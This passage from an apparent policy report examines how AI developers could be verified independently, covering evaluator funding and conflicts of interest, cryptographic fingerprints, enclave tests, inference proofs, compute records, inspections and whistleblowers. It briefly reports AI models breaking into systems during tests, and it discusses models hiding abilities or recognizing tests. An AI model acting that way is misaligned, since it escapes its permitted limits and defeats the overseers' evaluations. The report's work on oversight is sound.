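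Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used FINRA's public database to study financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Around half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA evidently tolerated many repeat offenders, but it also published the records that let outsiders discover this. The American AI testing center does not currently publish comparable records. Nobody knows how the same advisers would have behaved under a purely public regulator.

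FINRA's powers are also open to legal challenge. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power on its own. A private AI body would face the same objection if it tried to ban a model without an official's approval.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing one would barely affect its budget. If five AI developers shared the cost of a standards body equally, each would provide 20% of its money, and any of them could threaten to leave as long as membership was voluntary. Compulsory membership would remove that threat, but the five developers would still be the body's only source of money and its main source of knowledge.

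Letting developers design the first tests makes this worse. A developer that has written a test knows how to prepare a model for it, and all five want tests that none of them will fail. Rivalry offers some protection, since each would like to expose weaknesses in the others' models. The body could use this rivalry by inviting every developer to propose tests, then having staff with no ties to any of them select the tests and write the questions in secret.

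### The evaluators available now

All of these plans need evaluators, and the signatories of the White House accord need theirs by December 31. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, September 2026) found that many groups already test AI, but that some White House officials and AI executives consider those groups too close to the leading companies.

METR is funded by donations and has said that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. The largest donation it has announced, about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists. METR does accept computing credits from developers. These cost developers little, but METR could not run large tests without them. Developers provide the credits voluntarily, but a law could require them to provide whatever computing a test needs.

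For-profit firms are more willing to accept payment. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Irregular, a security company that tests models for leading developers, announced $80 million from investors in 2025. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations focus on performance and neglect other issues, such as how often a model writes software with security holes. Syphard's firm sells a competing service, which gives him an interest in criticizing existing evaluations, but Curi also notes that some evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models.

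Hiring an outside tester can create dangers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic traced three of its models' break-ins to a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. When two organizations run a test together, each may assume the other has checked for an internet connection.

Evaluators have close personal ties to AI developers. METR helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials say that the field has always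 been small, and that people from the laboratories are well suited to judge what models can do.

By the spokesperson's account, the investigator had no spouse on the board during the work. But Christiano had worked at OpenAI years before, so the appointment was not the first connection. Nothing in the report suggests that any of this changed the findings. The usual standard for auditors, however, does not require evidence of bias. American rules would generally bar an accountant from auditing a company if the accountant's spouse sat on its board.

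The AI field could not apply every such rule today without losing many of its best evaluators. Disclosure would drive away far fewer of them. An evaluation organization could publish each team member's previous employers, shares in the developers it checks, and close relatives who work there, and keep anyone with recent ties to a developer from checking it. California's one-year rule for auditors already does part of this. Under a one-year rule, METR's new employee could work on Google's models immediately and on Anthropic's after a year.

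Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models. They would have the expertise, and as rivals they would be unlikely to be suspected of leniency. But a company would gain by failing its rival's model, and neither would want to show the other how its best system works.

### Four ways to pay

Bond ratings are a rare test of what happens when the payer changes. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors for most corporate ratings until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did in the years between. After 1974 the difference disappeared because Standard & Poor's had raised its ratings. Together with the Gujarat experiment, this is strong evidence against letting developers hire and pay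 their own verifiers.

The alternatives have weaknesses too:

| Who pays | Who could cut the money after an unwelcome finding | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Needs no public money | The checker wants to be rehired |
| A compulsory levy on developers | Officials, or Congress after lobbying | Grows with the industry | Developers may fight the size of the levy |
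| The state, from taxes | Congress or the White House | Developers have no direct hold | Small budgets and political pressure |
| Philanthropy | The donors | Can check companies without an invitation to bid | Depends on a few people's interests |

A levy on AI developers could raise enough money without burdening them much. At 0.1% of revenue, Anthropic alone would have paid about $16 million for the first half of 2026, slightly more than the American testing center received for the whole year. In 2002, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and funded it with a compulsory fee on those listed companies. The SEC approves the board's budget, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't respond by paying less. Nuclear plants also pay compulsory fees to fund their regulator.

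State funding gives developers less to complain about, but the testing center's small budget and suppressed assessments show the risk of relying on state funding alone. Donations have supported some of the most independent work so far, but a nonprofit that refuses a developer's money may still depend on donors who own shares in that developer. Jaan Tallinn, one of the best-known donors to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021. Employees who became rich when Anthropic went public could be among the field's largest donors in future. Evaluators should therefore publish the names of their major donors and any large holdings those donors have in the companies under review.

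Who chooses the verifier may matter even more than who pays. If a levy paid for the work but each developer still picked its verifier, a lenient verifier would still get more business. A developer could pay its verifier directly without gaining much influence if officials assigned the verifier and set the fee in advance. Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to have officials do both without spending more public money on verifiers' fees.

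## Checks made from outside the company

Even a verifier that officials choose and pay will spend weeks among a developer's staff, but a regulator can learn some things without sending anybody. It can confirm which model took a test, find out whether someone has altered a log, or estimate how much computing a developer rented. It may also receive a report of a violation from an employee it has never met. Officials can repeat most of these checks every month without getting to know anyone at the company, which raises the question of whether a worthwhile check needs deep and continuing access.

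### Fingerprints of models and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one number in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string, so the string works as a fingerprint. A developer that publishes the fingerprint of a model's weights commits itself to that exact model without revealing the weights.

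Matching fingerprints prove that two files are identical, but they don't show whether the model is dangerous or whether the developer has another model. Harmless changes also alter the fingerprint, so a developer that compresses a model to run it more cheaply has to explain the new fingerprint.

The same technique protects records. A developer could publish one fingerprint each evening for that day's log of training runs, releases and monitoring alerts. If an auditor later asked for the log of March 3, the developer could not rewrite it without causing a mismatch with the published fingerprint. However, the fingerprint would not reveal lies written into the log that day or events that nobody logged.

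The auditor can check a random sample of entries against other evidence. If a fraction p of the entries is false, a sample of k entries contains at least one false one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives an example in which 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreports 0.1% of its records. That chance is the same for a million records or a billion, but a single false entry among a billion would almost certainly go undetected.

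### A secret test on a sealed machine

Suppose a regulator wants to test a developer's newest model on secret questions about biological weapons. The developer won't hand over the weights, and the regulator won't share the questions because the developer could train the model to pass.

They can use an enclave, a sealed environment whose contents the hardware keeps encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of such a test. A regulator could use their design like this:

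1. The developer publishes the fingerprint of the model it plans to release. The regulator publishes the fingerprint of its questions, so that it can't change them after seeing the result.
2. An enclave starts on a machine that both sides accept. The chip takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. Both sides check that this is the software they agreed on.
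3. The developer sends in its encrypted weights, and the regulator sends in its encrypted questions.
4. The enclave takes the fingerprint of the weights, runs the questions and calculates a score.
5. It releases a signed statement containing the score and the fingerprints of the model and the questions, then shuts down.
6. The regulator compares the model's fingerprint with the one the developer published.
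7. After release, the machines that serve customers run in enclaves too, and produce signed statements of which weights they have loaded. The regulator opens an ordinary account and checks these statements at random times.

Without the seventh step, a developer could send a cautious model to the test and sell a different one. With it, the regulator knows that the tested model is the released one and has never seen the weights or visited the company. Several people and organizations still have to be trustworthy, though:

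| Who or what | What could go wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | It mishandles its keys, or colludes with the machine's host | A second run on another maker's chips |
| Host of the machine | Someone attacks the hardware physically | A guarded data center that neither side owns |
| Agreed software | It has a flaw or a hidden way to send data out | Public code that outsiders can rebuild and compare |
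| Service that checks signatures | It belongs to an interested party | Each side checks for itself |
| Product around the model | Filters or hidden instructions differ between the test and the sale | Fingerprints of the whole product |
| Developer | It runs another model that it never declared | Computing records and employees' reports |
| Regulator | Its questions leak, or measure the wrong thing | Fresh questions and outside review |

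It matters who hosts the machine, because in 2025 researchers disclosed practical enclave attacks that require physical access to it, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) recounts. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one maker's enclaves, says users have to trust the host not to carry out such attacks. A second run on different chips also adds risk, since one broken enclave is then enough to leak the weights or the questions, as Schnabl and colleagues point out.

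### Google's pilot

In the most realistic trial so far, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private questions about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had seen. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own set of questions.

The pilot kept each side's material secret, but it relied heavily on Google, which owned the model, hosted the machine and ran the services that signed and verified the enclave's report. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code, because some of it was proprietary. The pilot also included no check that the tested copy was the one Google's customers use. An auditor would not have to trust a developer as much if the developer rented the machines from an unrelated company.

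Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that well-configured models ran only about 1% to 3% slower in enclaves on Nvidia's B200 chips, while training was 10% to 13% slower. Both authors work for a company in the enclave business, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

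Some tests require examining the model's internals, for example to find an ability that the model hides when questioned. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe how the Brussels think tank Pour Demain did this in an enclave with an open model of about 744 billion parameters. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the hardware for such work as ready, but the layer that would give evaluators their measurements still has to be built and tested. The largest models also pose a problem because their weights fill several terabytes, which current enclaves don't handle well, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of verification researchers.

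None of the three American state laws requires developers to take part in any of this. The European Commission could probably order developers to do so under its power to demand technical access to a model.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone confirm the result of a computation without seeing its secret inputs. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its model. For each reply, it can then produce a proof that this model, given this question, generated this text. Anyone can check the proof with an ordinary computer, without having to trust the chip maker or the host.

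Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. It proves about 110 tokens a second on one graphics chip, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At its reported speed, FlashProve would prove that many in about nine seconds.

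FlashProve works on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token. Commercial services normally use decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies researchers generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the whole-number model at every position. A developer would therefore have to change how it serves its model before anyone could use these proofs on it, and Anthropic has announced no plan to do so for Claude.

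*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a second prototype, which proves how a whole reply was generated, including the random choices. But each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal them, so the prototype suits open models, whose weights are already public.

| Prototype | Largest model | Extra cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | about 48 times the price of a graphics chip | Ran on ordinary processors |
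| Enclave, Trask and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | not measured | Much trust in Google |
| Enclave with a view inside the model, McCann-Sayles and Verma | about 744 billion | 33% to 38% | Used an open model |
| FlashProve, Help Net Security | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times ordinary use | At most 1,024 tokens |
| Sable, Solberg | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times ordinary use | Does not hide the weights |

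A regulator could ask for proofs of one random reply in 10,000, which would add about 0.9% to the developer's computing. Proving every reply would be impractical, because each proof takes 90 times the normal computing. The developer couldn't cheat by switching models after the request, because the customer already has the original reply.

Proofs require less computation if the regulator accepts some chance of missing a cheat. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer takes a fingerprint of the whole computation, then reveals a few randomly chosen parts of the computation. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the fingerprint took 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system needed 388 seconds for a full proof. However, each check discloses some of the model's weights.

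Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proof that took about 131 seconds for a 512-token sample on a 13-billion-parameter model, but developers train their largest models on trillions of tokens.

### Records from computing providers

A developer that rents its chips leaves records with the provider. Suppose it trains a model with 10^26 operations, California's threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that, so the run would occupy 100,000 chips for about 29 days. The provider's bills would show a job of that size, and an official could compare them with what the developer had declared.

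The records show how much computing a customer used, but much less about what it was for. Serving a popular model to customers can use as many chips as training a new one. A developer can also split a run between providers, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better training methods keep reducing the amount of computing worth hiding. Google, Meta and xAI own large data centers, where the developer itself keeps the records. The local electricity company would still notice a run of that size, which would draw more than 100 megawatts.

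Researchers have proposed ways to get better records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a certificate from the chip itself. The developer would declare whether a job was training or ordinary use, and the system's software would check the declaration. Cankaya and colleagues instead propose putting a device on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The device would fingerprint all the traffic and give the regulator only the fingerprints. The regulator could later pick some at random and have the developer submit the original data to a secure facility for checking.

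They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, but nobody has built one. The device would not cover work whose results never leave the building, or a data center the regulator doesn't know exists.

### Secret questions through an ordinary account

A regulator can already do the simplest outside check, which is to open accounts under names the developer doesn't know, mix secret test questions with everyday ones, and grade the answers. Unlike a test of the weights alone, this tests what customers get, including the filters.

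A regulator can safely use each test question only once, because the developer receives it in plain text. Leaks happen even without bad intent. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong signs of leaked test material in about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons may also get the regulator's account banned, and no account gives access to a model that the company keeps for internal use. Outside researchers face the same limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that third parties often get only this kind of access, and only at the developer's discretion.

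The developer, or a company that resells its model, might also answer some requests with a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well tests of the text can detect this and discusses enclaves as a possible remedy. If a provider switches models for one request in ten, a sample of 200 answers contains only about 20 from the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that earlier tests could not detect switching at this rate once they were adjusted to tolerate legitimate differences in settings. Its own method scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. To calculate those scores, a regulator would need a trusted copy of the model, which it doesn't have for a closed model.

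### Visits at random times

Some duties concern people and buildings, such as who can enter the room where the model weights are stored. Inspectors have to visit the site to check these, but they don't need to be stationed there.

There is good evidence that rare inspections can change behavior. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 California workplaces chosen at random for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, with no detectable loss of jobs. Those inspectors had rules about machinery and ladders that they could apply during a visit, but inspectors of AI developers mostly lack such rules.

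Deterrence also depends on the penalty. A company that weighs only money will obey if

penalty > gain from the violation / chance of getting caught.

Suppose officials make twelve surprise visits a year and a company can save $10 million by skipping a safeguard. To deter this, the penalty must exceed about $16 million if the violation lasts a month (a 64% chance of getting caught), and about $300 million if it lasts a day (a 3% chance). California caps penalties at $1 million, while the EU could just about reach $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue, so rare visits would work better as a deterrent in the EU.

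### Employees and incident reports

A regulator can receive tips without any access to the developer, and tips expose a lot of wrongdoing in other industries. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that tips had uncovered 43% of the cases in its worldwide survey, with about half of the tips coming from employees. These figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered, so they don't show how many employees kept quiet.

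Of the fraud whistleblowers Dyck and his colleagues could name, all of them employees, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where American law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

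SB 53 offers no such reward. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it bans retaliation against employees who tell the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. But it protects only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. METR's evaluators are not Anthropic's employees, so neither law seems to stop the company from ending their access.

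EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and the AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool. Fist and colleagues want the US Congress to pass nationwide whistleblower protections.

A reward on the health care model might not persuade many AI employees. Even 30% of California's maximum penalty is only $300,000, and some employees own shares worth millions. OpenAI also used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after journalists reported it, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

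Incident reports come from the company, so a regulator learns only what the company noticed and decided to report. Fist and colleagues write that two federal bills would extend these reports to models that developers use only internally. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of a critical incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also cover an internal model that showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research. In California, members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so officials can learn what a company left out.

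Aviation gets far more reports by making them safer to file. Pilots and air traffic controllers send about 100,000 a year to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. Staff at AI companies could report to a similar system, run by a body that cannot issue fines.

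### Whether it was the right test

The technical methods can prove that a stated test ran on a stated model and produced a stated score, but they can't prove that the test was well chosen.

If the German banks' supervisors had held perfect cryptographic evidence that each bank ran exactly the model they had approved, the estimates of risk would have been just as wrong. An AI test with too small a computing budget would also receive a flawless certificate, and a model can recognize a test inside an enclave as easily as anywhere else. The certificate might even do harm if the developer advertised it and officials stopped asking questions.

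Some important findings also don't start from a test. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, for example, relied partly on staff interviews, which a remote check could not have replaced.

Supporters of remote checks can rightly reply that automating routine work frees scarce inspectors to exercise judgment, but it may save little time. If five developers each released a model every month, and a specialist needed three days each time to confirm the version and the test, the work would take 180 days a year, less than one full-time job at an agency of 30 people. For now, the legal agreements and code review could easily take longer.

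The gain in independence looks larger. An agency that can run its own test every month no longer has to ask the developer for a favor each time, so it has less to lose by reporting a bad result. It will still need people who know what current models can do, and many of them learned this while working for developers. But it could consult them for a few weeks a year and run the resulting tests without them.
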